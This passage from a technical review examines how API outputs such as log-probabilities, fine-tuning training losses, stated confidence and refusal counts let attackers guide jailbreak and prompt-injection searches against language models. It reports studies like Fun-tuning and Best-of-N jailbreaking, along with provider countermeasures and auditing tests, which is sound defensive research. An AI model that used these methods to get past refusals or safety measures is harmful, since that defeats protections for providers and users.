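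Returning fewer log-probabilities may not hinder a jailbreaker at all. Someone who wants to know whether a model is getting closer to complying needs the probabilities of only a few tokens, not all 100,000. If those tokens are already among the five most likely, a top-5 reply is as useful as a top-20 reply. If a token falls outside the top five, logit bias can bring it back. A shorter list is therefore a much stronger restriction when the provider has also removed logit bias.

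### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI's later restrictions depend instead on whether a model is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate thoughts, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* say such models have lacked log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In a sample GPT-5 reply in Microsoft's documentation, the log-probabilities field is empty. OpenAI's reasoning models also don't accept a logit bias on Microsoft's platform.

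Some GPT-5 models let developers turn reasoning off, which restored log-probabilities, though not reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 this way. Every model tested returned a log-probability for the chosen token, but several produced server errors when a user asked for two or more alternatives.

The same division applies to GPT-6. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. This means that developers can't get log-probabilities from OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 model, though they can from some of the cheaper ones.

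OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model also rejects requests to turn reasoning off, so it probably can't return log-probabilities if the GPT-6 rule still applies.

Google's policy has been less steady. Some early users could get log-probabilities from Gemini, but with a daily limit that one developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached after three calls. Another, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, says that over almost a year access came and went and moved between Google's two developer interfaces. In July 2025, Google officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented it as a way to see why the model chose one word over another.

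By late April 2026, developers were reporting that Gemini 3 and 3.1 had stopped returning log-probabilities. The change came overnight, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, and one user said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. That may have been a temporary fault, because J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. J_Kvt asked whether their absence in the newer models was a bug or a decision. The answer, posted by August 2026, was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

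The forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and it doesn't cover Gemini 4. Google may also have restricted log-probabilities in its newer Interactions API. A developer who moved to it reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the settings for requesting them were missing.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists log-probabilities and logit bias as ignored. A developer can request either without getting an error, but the reply's log-probability field is always empty.

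| Models | Log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not | Inference from the GPT-6 rule |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Reply in Google's forum |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Anthropic's documentation |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. From Claude 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models return an error for any temperature below 1, and its compatible interface reduces higher values to 1. This would complicate the search in the three-token example, where the model always writes its most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens at random, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, the attacker gets inconsistent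 replies and has to repeat queries.

### Stated reasons and guesses

The evidence for a security motive is strongest for the 2024 changes. Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, say that both companies acted in response to their attack, to prevent model stealing. Nothing in their account suggests that either company was trying to stop jailbreaks.

The companies explained the later restrictions in much less detail. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 gives no reason. Users in the GPT-5.2 thread quote an error message stating that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, but the message doesn't explain why. The reply in Google's forum confirms that the change was intentional but doesn't give a reason.

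Outsiders have suggested several motives, though their suggestions are not evidence of what the companies intended. Finlayson and colleagues think that providers limit their outputs mainly because full lists of probabilities are large and expensive to send. They think providers may also want to prevent abuse, including distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suspected that OpenAI disliked what log-probabilities revealed, such as how much its models' answers varied between identical requests.

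Providers also have a plausible technical reason to drop log-probabilities from reasoning models. Suppose a model gets 42 in half of its attempts at a hard sum and 44 in the other half. Once its hidden reasoning reaches 42, the model will almost certainly write "42" in its answer. The log-probability of that token would then suggest near certainty, although the model had only an even chance of reaching that answer. To report the model's actual uncertainty, the provider would have to account for the hidden reasoning as well.

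The same effect could make log-probabilities less useful to an attacker, even if the provider still returned them with reasoning turned on. If a model decides during its hidden reasoning to refuse, it may start writing the refusal with a probability close to 1, whether the decision was clear or borderline. The log-probabilities might then carry less information about how close the model came to complying. The companies' documentation doesn't cover the size of this loss, which would have to be measured.

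### What honest users lose

Developers use log-probabilities to estimate how confident a model is in its answers. One company used them to judge answers that GPT-4o and its smaller version drew from retrieved documents. It had to remove the feature when it switched to GPT-5 mini, and a developer asked in OpenAI's forum how else to score confidence. The developer who reported that Gemini 3 had suddenly stopped returning log-probabilities had been using the model as a classifier and requesting the top five with each answer.

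Withholding log-probabilities also affects honest users, such as a developer who uses a model to sort customer messages into "complaint" and "other". With log-probabilities, the developer can accept a "complaint" label with a probability of 0.98 and send one with a probability of 0.55 to a human. Without them, the developer sees the same label for both messages. The developer could estimate the probabilities by repeating each query and counting the answers, but even 100 repetitions can leave a typical error of five percentage points. Honest users, like attackers, then have to pay for the extra queries, and they may have millions of messages to sort.

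OpenAI has since restored part of this service in another form, the Decisions API, which it made generally available in October 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Developers can use it to check a condition, choose from fixed options or score something against a list of criteria. When Willison asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0 (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026). The API costs 10 cents per million input tokens, and output is free.

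OpenAI still sells some scores, but they come from a model built with GPT-6 Luna. A developer therefore can't use them to find out how much probability GPT-6 Astra gave its own answer, and an attacker can't use them to measure directly how close Astra came to complying.

Removing logit bias also takes away a tool that researchers have used to force a model's output into a required format and to imitate the effects of further training without changing the model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent their attack without making the interface much less useful or drastically changing the model's design.

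They also argue that providers might do better to leave the leak open, because customers can use it to check which model they are getting. The set of outputs a model can produce differs between models and changes when the provider updates the weights, so it works as a signature. A customer who can recover full probabilities can tell whether a provider has quietly changed a model or is passing off an open model as its own. Customers lose this check when a provider withholds both log-probabilities and logit bias.

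## Other outputs that can replace log-probabilities

In late 2024, Google's Gemini API returned no log-probabilities, but its fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples, reported a number that carried almost the same information. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used that number to guide attacks on two Gemini models.

### Why a training loss is a score

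Each fine-tuning example pairs an input $X$ with the output $Y$ that the customer wants. As it trains, the service reports a training loss, which measures how far the model is from writing $Y$. The standard loss for language models is the log-probability of the wanted output with its sign reversed:

$$L(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} \ln P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_l$ are the tokens of $Y$. The wolf classifier from the first section gave "fox" a probability of 0.10, so a customer who wanted "fox" would see a loss of 2.30. If a small change to the picture raised that probability to 0.15, the loss would fall to 1.90.

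Unlike a list of top log-probabilities, the loss lets an attacker score any text without logit bias, however unlikely the model is to write it. This is possible because the attacker, as the customer, chooses the target output.

Training normally changes the model, which would spoil the measurement. But customers choose the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. The Gemini API accepted rates so low that the model stayed practically the same, so the losses were close to those of the model everyone else was using.

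### Testing the relation

Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so Labunets and colleagues compared it with log-probabilities from Vertex AI, which still gave an average for each response. They assumed that both interfaces served the same model. The results fitted

$$L = K(X) + l\,a,$$

where $a$ is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed, and $K(X)$ is an unexplained offset that depends only on the input. Across ten open-ended questions, the correlation between loss and log-probability approached 1 as the answers got longer. The second term grows with the length of the answer, while the offset doesn't.

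For short outputs, the offset can hide a real improvement, because an attacker who changes the input also changes $K(X)$. The researchers therefore ran a second test on three questions with short answers, such as "Great Dane". In each of 100 repetitions per question, they made ten slightly different versions of the question, picked the one with the lowest training loss, and checked its rank by log-probability. The pick was usually among the top few but not always first, so the loss was a less reliable measure for short outputs than for long ones, where it was nearly exact.

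The service also shuffled the losses before reporting them, but it used the same order for every job of a given size. The researchers recovered that order with errors in 7% to 8% of positions.

### What the loss added to the attack

The attacks were prompt injections, which hide an attacker's instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's. Labunets and colleagues took 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests from Meta, and searched for additions that made each injection more effective. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

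| Feedback | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No search, original injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with training losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half of the total gain. The rest came from trying many variations and keeping each example's best result over all rounds, so even a search with worthless feedback did better than the original injection.

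Each example took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which lasted 15 hours in total on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google charged nothing for fine-tuning. Each job scored 1,000 inputs, so the attack used about 90,000 scores per example, and counting only jobs makes the search look more efficient than it was.

The benefit of the losses didn't always carry over to other models. Additions found using the losses on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for those found using random numbers instead.

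### Google's response

The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³, so customers could no longer train a model without really changing it. It also raised the minimum batch size, the number of examples the service processes together, from one to four. Google said it wanted to stop attackers from matching losses to individual inputs.

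Both limits also affect honest developers. Labunets and colleagues point out that the best learning rate depends on dataset size, and that low rates often make training more stable. They doubt that restricting such settings can work as a general defence. They also considered shuffling the losses differently each time, which would only slow an attacker, and scanning the training data for attacks, which an attacker could evade by disguising the data.

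OpenAI set a higher minimum around January 2025, while the researchers were testing its service and before they had sent it any report. The researchers don't know why OpenAI made the change.

Google's fix soon became irrelevant on the Gemini API. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API has had no model that supports fine-tuning since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025. That page, last updated in November 2025, doesn't mention the attack and says fine-tuning continues on Vertex AI. In the forum thread *Gemini 1.5 Flash tuning support removed on free tier?*, a developer reported that their team had lost access to models it had already tuned, and the developer knew of no way to move them to Vertex AI.

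### A model's stated confidence

An attacker can also get a score by asking the model how sure it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested this on text classification. The attack replaced words with synonyms until the model gave a wrong label, keeping each replacement that lowered the model's stated confidence in the right label. To measure that confidence, the attack asked the model for several guesses about each text, had it rate each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest", and combined the ratings into one number.

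They tested two small open models on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG-News), and answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). The table compares their attack's success rates with those of two attacks that use only the label.

| Model | Task | TextHoaxer (labels) | SSPAttack (labels) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
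| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | AG-News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | AG-News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Stated confidence had a higher success rate in all six cases, though on SST-2 with Mistral the margin was under two points. This is stronger evidence for its value than its lower query count. On SST-2 with Llama 3, its successful attacks took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack, but these averages exclude queries used in failed attempts, and SSPAttack stops quickly when it fails. Dividing all queries by the number of successes gives roughly 110 for both attacks on that task. On StrategyQA, it gives 19 for stated confidence and 27 for SSPAttack.

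The synonyms fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o less often, but using its stated confidence still helped the attack. It succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 5.3% for SSPAttack, and on 29.7% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 20.0%.

### How calibration limits the signal

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. On the three tasks, the two small models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points on average. An attacker doesn't need an exact match, because even if a model always overstates its confidence by ten points, the attacker can still tell which of two inputs gives the lower confidence.

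The attacker needs the confidence to change when the hidden score changes slightly, and the usual measures of calibration don't test this directly. Formento and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated one class from another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 3 scored 0.97 on SST-2 and only 0.66 on StrategyQA, yet the attack did far better on StrategyQA. One likely reason is that the model answered only 60% of those questions correctly before the attack, so many of its correct answers may have been close to the decision boundary.

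The attack's success also depends on how finely the model can express its confidence. When the researchers replaced the set of rated guesses with a single number between 0 and 1, the success rate on StrategyQA fell from 45.7% to 25.9%, below SSPAttack's 29.7%. On SST-2 it fell only from 19.7% to 16.7%.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues found an extreme case of this coarseness in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025). They asked an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate its confidence in an image label while an attack gradually changed the image. The ratings were mostly 0, 5 or 95, so they showed almost none of the attack's gradual progress. The model was much better at comparing two images. When it wrongly reported progress, the real difference was usually small, but it also missed many real improvements.

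An attacker who saw only text and used comparisons instead of ratings did about as well as one with log-probabilities. On 56 prompt injections against GPT-4o, the text-only attack succeeded on 75.0% and the log-probability attack on 76.8%, a difference of one test case. In jailbreak tests on GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only attack succeeded on 98% and the log-probability attack on 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the log-probability attack triggered the model's defences more often.

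More capable models often gave better feedback. In the image tests, the attack succeeded on 5% of images against the smallest Qwen model, which always chose the first option, and on 47% against the largest. But training can remove this feedback. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make comparisons during jailbreak attempts. All these models are now old, and the trend may not hold for models that have learned to refuse such comparisons.

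### Comparing providers

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against Claude models, which returned no log-probabilities, using methods that didn't need them. It reports the same rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which did return log-probabilities. Ranking providers by log-probability access alone would therefore have misled a buyer about how well their models resisted these attacks.

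A 100% success rate on every model doesn't show that withholding log-probabilities is useless, because it doesn't measure how much more work one model took to attack than another. Most of the attacks on Claude also relied on an interface option unrelated to log-probabilities, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) notes that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it. A fair comparison therefore has to be recent and cover the whole interface and the model's training.

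### What else a provider would have to restrict

Removing log-probabilities does not fully hide the score, because several other outputs rise and fall with it, including some that are ordinary text.

Visible reasoning can replace log-probabilities. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) estimates a model's confidence by comparing successive stretches of its written reasoning with a fixed set of possible answers. Consistent with this, Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw the reasoning needed fewer queries than those who saw logits. Even plain answers carry some information about confidence. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) trained a simple statistical model to predict from a language model's responses whether an answer was correct, and found that a predictor built for one language model also worked well on others.

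The table lists the main candidates. Some of the remedies come from the studies above, and others follow from how each signal works.

| Output | Possible remedy | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Minimum learning rate and batch size, coarser rounding | Less control over training and less detail about its progress |
| Average log-probability of a response | Coarser rounding or removal | Worse estimates of which answers to trust |
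| Stated confidence | Fewer levels, or refusal when queries look like a search | Less help in deciding which answers to check |
| Comparisons between inputs | Training the model to refuse comparisons that would guide an attack | Some harmless comparisons refused by mistake |
| Visible reasoning | Delay, a summary or removal | Errors in the reasoning are harder to find |
| Ordinary answers | Limits on long series of similar queries | Interruptions for developers testing small variations |

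**Coarser rounding** hides small improvements. Sample losses in *Fun-tuning* have five decimal places. If an attacker raises the probability of the wanted output by a tenth, the loss falls by about 0.095, which is easy to see at that precision. If the loss were rounded to whole numbers, it would usually stay the same, and the attacker would need to multiply the probability by about 2.7 to be sure of seeing a change. A developer could still see the loss fall from 3 to 1 during training, but couldn't choose between two settings with nearly equal results. Rounding still leaves some signal, because each point where the rounded loss changes acts as a decision boundary.

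Delaying replies gives less protection when each reply contains many scores. Making customers wait an extra hour for each training job's losses would have lengthened the attack on Gemini 1.0 Pro from 15 hours to 105. Reporting only one average loss per job would have slowed it far more, because collecting 90,000 separate scores at ten minutes a job would take 625 days if the jobs ran one after another. Parallel jobs or a more efficient search would shorten that. Reporting only the average would also deprive developers of the record of how the loss fell during training.

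Removing these outputs is the most reliable remedy, but it also harms users the most. Researchers already use such substitutes because providers withhold token probabilities; *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), for instance, uses stated confidence and repeated sampling. Formento and colleagues argue against blocking stated confidence or deliberately distorting it, since people want models that can express doubt. They suggest looking instead for signs that someone is searching for an attack, such as many near-identical queries or confidence that keeps falling from one query to the next.

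### Auditing an interface

A provider can test for these leaks because it knows the hidden scores. It can take pairs of slightly different inputs and measure how often each output correctly indicates which input has the higher score. An output that carries no information about the scores will do so about half the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence of a leak.

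The formula for noisy replies in the HopSkipJump section roughly indicates how serious a leak is. If the errors are independent, an attacker needs about four times as many comparisons when the output is right 75% of the time as when it is always right, and 100 times as many when it is right 55% of the time. A provider may therefore be able to tolerate a weak signal where queries are expensive, but not where one free job returns a thousand scores.

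The random-number control in *Fun-tuning* is a more direct test. The provider runs the same attack with the real output and with random numbers in its place, and the difference in success shows how much the output helps the attacker. This takes longer than checking pairs, but it measures the harm, including any benefit from combining many weak signals.

Either test has to cover every interface that serves the model. In 2024, Vertex AI returned average log-probabilities that the Gemini API withheld, and the Gemini API's fine-tuning service revealed almost the same scores. Another company may run some of these interfaces, as Amazon did when it offered fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

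## Searching with only a refusal as feedback

Even if a provider withholds log-probabilities, training losses and visible reasoning, users can still see whether it refuses, so an attacker gets one bit per query. For attacks on images, an attacker who loses all the magnitudes needs only 57% more queries for a rough gradient estimate, by the calculation in the HopSkipJump section. For text, finding out which of two attempts is better can take hundreds of times more queries without the magnitudes. Some attacks avoid these extra queries because they never make such comparisons.

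### Why a refusal carries less information than an image label

Because text is discrete, an attacker can't stay near the decision boundary and test tiny changes that flip the decision about half the time, as they could with an image. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that automated searches for jailbreaks are therefore extremely inefficient and close to random search, even when they use the model's gradients, and that human experts often find the best attacks.

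Most failed attempts also look the same. If a model refuses one wording 99% of the time and another 98% of the time, the second is twice as likely to succeed, but trying each once will almost always produce two refusals.

An attempt that gets past the refusal may still give the attacker nothing of value. Someone who wants an image classifier to label a wolf "dog" has succeeded once it does, but a language model can avoid refusing and still not answer the question. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the test only checked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a language model judged the content. It ranked best of the eight on the first test and worst on the second. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers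 reviewed gave the request back instead of answering it.

Answers that look useful can also be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, so that they could check the jailbroken answers. Every jailbreak they tested got past the maths refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A search that uses only the refusal bit may therefore lead to replies that are worthless to the attacker.

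### Methods that read the whole reply

PAIR and TAP, two widely used automated jailbreak methods, get more than one bit from each query. Both use a second language model to propose new attempts, and this model sees the target's written response. Even a refusal may show what triggered it, and a partial answer shows much more. Results for these methods therefore don't measure what a refusal-only attacker can do. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated that attackers who see only the written answer need about a thousand queries. PAIR was one of the methods behind that estimate, so the figure may be too low for an attacker who learns only whether the target refused.

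Reading the target's replies helps an attacker less when the refusals are all alike. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran several methods against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with up to 100 queries per request. TAP's success rate was 91.5% on Llama and 22.5% on gpt-oss. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also uses the target's replies, fell from 92.0% to 16.0%, and the researchers suggest that gpt-oss's highly uniform refusals gave it little useful feedback. Best-of-N sampling, which sends random variations of a request and ignores the replies, fell only from 96.0% to 71.0%.

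A provider can push an attacker towards one-bit feedback by using the same short refusal every time, but honest users then don't learn why the model refused or how to rephrase a legitimate question.

### How many samples a comparison takes

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two prompts a model refuses less often, and can only count refusals. If the true refusal rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the standard formula for the number of samples needed from each prompt is

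$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, so that two equally good prompts would appear to differ only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For refusal rates of 99% and 98%, the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.0099+0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

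The comparison takes about 4,600 queries in all. In each row of the next table, the second prompt roughly doubles the odds of getting past the refusal.

| Refusal rate, first prompt | Refusal rate, second prompt | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 130 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 99% | 98% | 2,300 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 23,500 |

The first row resembles an image attacker's position at the decision boundary, and the last two are closer to the position of someone attacking a well-trained language model. The same improvement is about 18 times harder to detect at a refusal rate of 99% than at 50%.

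An automated search can work with less than 95% confidence at each step. With 130 samples from each prompt, the prompt with more successes is the better one about 75% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. By the earlier formula for noisy replies, a search with 75% accurate comparisons needs about four times as many comparisons as one with reliable comparisons. The equivalent of one reliable comparison therefore takes roughly 1,000 queries instead of 4,600.

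Comparing prompts also makes sense only for some attackers. The 4,600 queries would produce about 70 successes, so someone who wants a single harmful answer would have it long before finishing the comparison. Attackers need comparisons if they want a prompt that works reliably or on many requests, or if their attempts almost never succeed.

With log-probabilities, one query per prompt might be enough to compare two prompts. If the first token of the reply settles whether the model refuses, its probabilities show that the chance of not refusing is 1% for one prompt and 2% for the other. The logarithms of these, −4.61 and −3.91, are easy to tell apart. This works only if the interface returns log-probabilities for the relevant tokens, and only for refusals by the model itself, because a separate filter's decision doesn't appear in the model's log-probabilities.

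A single log-probability reading can also be slightly off. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent identical requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got log-probabilities that varied around an average (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). One reason is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic.

The researchers wanted to detect when a provider had quietly changed a model, which is the same statistical problem of telling two similar sources apart. They averaged ten readings of the log-probabilities for a single output token from each version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.915, while two text-only tests scored 0.670 and 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 or $332 with text.

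If an attacker also needed ten readings per prompt, the comparison would take 20 queries instead of 4,600, a 230-fold saving. Kaneko and Baldwin measured only a tenfold saving from logits, but their attackers without logits could still read full answers. An attacker can avoid some of the extra queries by first screening prompts on a surrogate.

### When repeating a query is useless

These sample counts assume that the system's replies vary. If a system always gives the same reply to the same text, the measured refusal rate is either 0% or 100%, and repeating the query adds no information. A deterministic input filter works this way, so a text it has blocked once will stay blocked until the provider changes the filter.

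The attacker then has to change the text. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the success rate of a repeated attack is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness in either the input or the target. It recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. The result is near 1 when almost every attempt produced a new reply and near 0 when most replies were repeats.

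Language models are seldom fully deterministic. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, a model should always choose its most likely token, but the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%. Rounding differences in the graphics cards probably caused some of the changes at temperature 0. Others were errors by the language model that labelled the replies, including at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model.

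Decisions varied mostly in borderline cases. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies led to the same decision. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm varied that much. Repeating a request may therefore help an attacker least where the model's training is clearest.

### Best-of-N sampling

The best-known attack of this kind comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Hughes, Price and colleagues sent a model up to 10,000 random variations of a harmful request and stopped at the first harmful answer. They generated each variation independently, without comparing earlier responses or using them to choose the next one. The attack needs only a way to recognise success, and the study used a GPT-4o classifier with human review of the answers it flagged.

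The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 89% |

A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded only 0.6% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests for each of the eight models in the main test. Making 100 attempts on every request cost $9 in total for GPT-4o. All the models date from 2024, and the researchers switched off the optional safety filter on Google's models.

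The attack succeeded mostly because the request was varied, not because the replies were random. Over 500 attempts, variations succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating the original text at temperature 1. At temperature 0, repeating the original barely helped, but variations still worked. Their success rate after 10,000 attempts was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Making the model's replies deterministic would therefore have stopped little of this attack.

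Withholding log-probabilities would not have prevented any of this, because the attack doesn't use them. But the attacker also learns little that can be reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also found no pattern that distinguished successful variations from failed ones.

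### Predicting success with more attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate $R$ after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law,

$$-\ln R = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table correspond to $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts $-\ln R$ roughly in half. On this curve, the success rate is about 62% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% only after about 3 million.

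The slow rise shows that some requests are much harder than others, so the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. If every attempt had the same chance of success $p$, the success rate after $N$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^N$. A rate of 41% after 100 attempts would then mean $p \approx 0.5\%$, and the rate would reach 99.5% after 1,000 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assumed that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If $R_n$ is the success rate after $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

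$$1-R_N \approx (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The more requests there are with a chance of success close to zero, the smaller the exponent $\alpha$ is and the more slowly the success rate rises.

The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. That method gives a request that failed all 100 attempts no chance of succeeding later, so it underestimates how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

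Both studies tested forecasts only up to about ten times the number of attempts they had observed. Biroli (*Escaping Alignment*, 2026) went from 100 attempts to 10,000 and found that the exponent isn't constant. It rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A constant exponent therefore predicts too many failures at large $N$, which would make a model look safer than it is. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

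Biroli compared forecasts of the share of requests that would still not have produced a harmful answer after 10,000 attempts. The tests covered two small Qwen models and three ways of labelling harmful answers. A fitted power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, and Feng and colleagues' method by a factor of up to 2. Biroli's model, which lets the exponent drift, was off by a factor of at most 1.2.

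Most of these tests could not be run on a commercial service that withholds its weights, because they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. The success rates also depend heavily on the automated judge. Human reviewers considered only 14% of the successes counted by the main judge to be harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter one. The drift appeared with both judges, so it probably isn't a labelling error.

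A forecast for 3 million attempts assumes that someone can send them all, so such a curve can't predict what happens if the provider changes the model or closes the account partway through.

### Comparing methods at equal budgets

Studies of different attacks often allow different numbers of queries, so their success rates aren't comparable. He and colleagues gave 11 methods the same query budget and counted every reply from the target against it, including refusals. The table shows average success rates for three of the methods on 100 harmful requests and five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o.

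| Queries per request | Best-of-N | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 36.8% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 54.4% | 71.6% |

TAP outperformed Best-of-N with up to ten queries, matched it at 30 and fell behind at 100. Reading the replies would therefore seem to help in a study that stopped at five queries, but not in one that ran to 100. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where random variation started behind a trained attack model and overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

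Best-of-N did much worse on newer models. With 20 queries per request, it succeeded on 7% of requests for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43% for the same three models. The power law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 25% after 20 attempts, about twice the rate for Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that newer models resist random variation better. But the two studies used different requests and judges, and He and colleagues ran every target at temperature 0.

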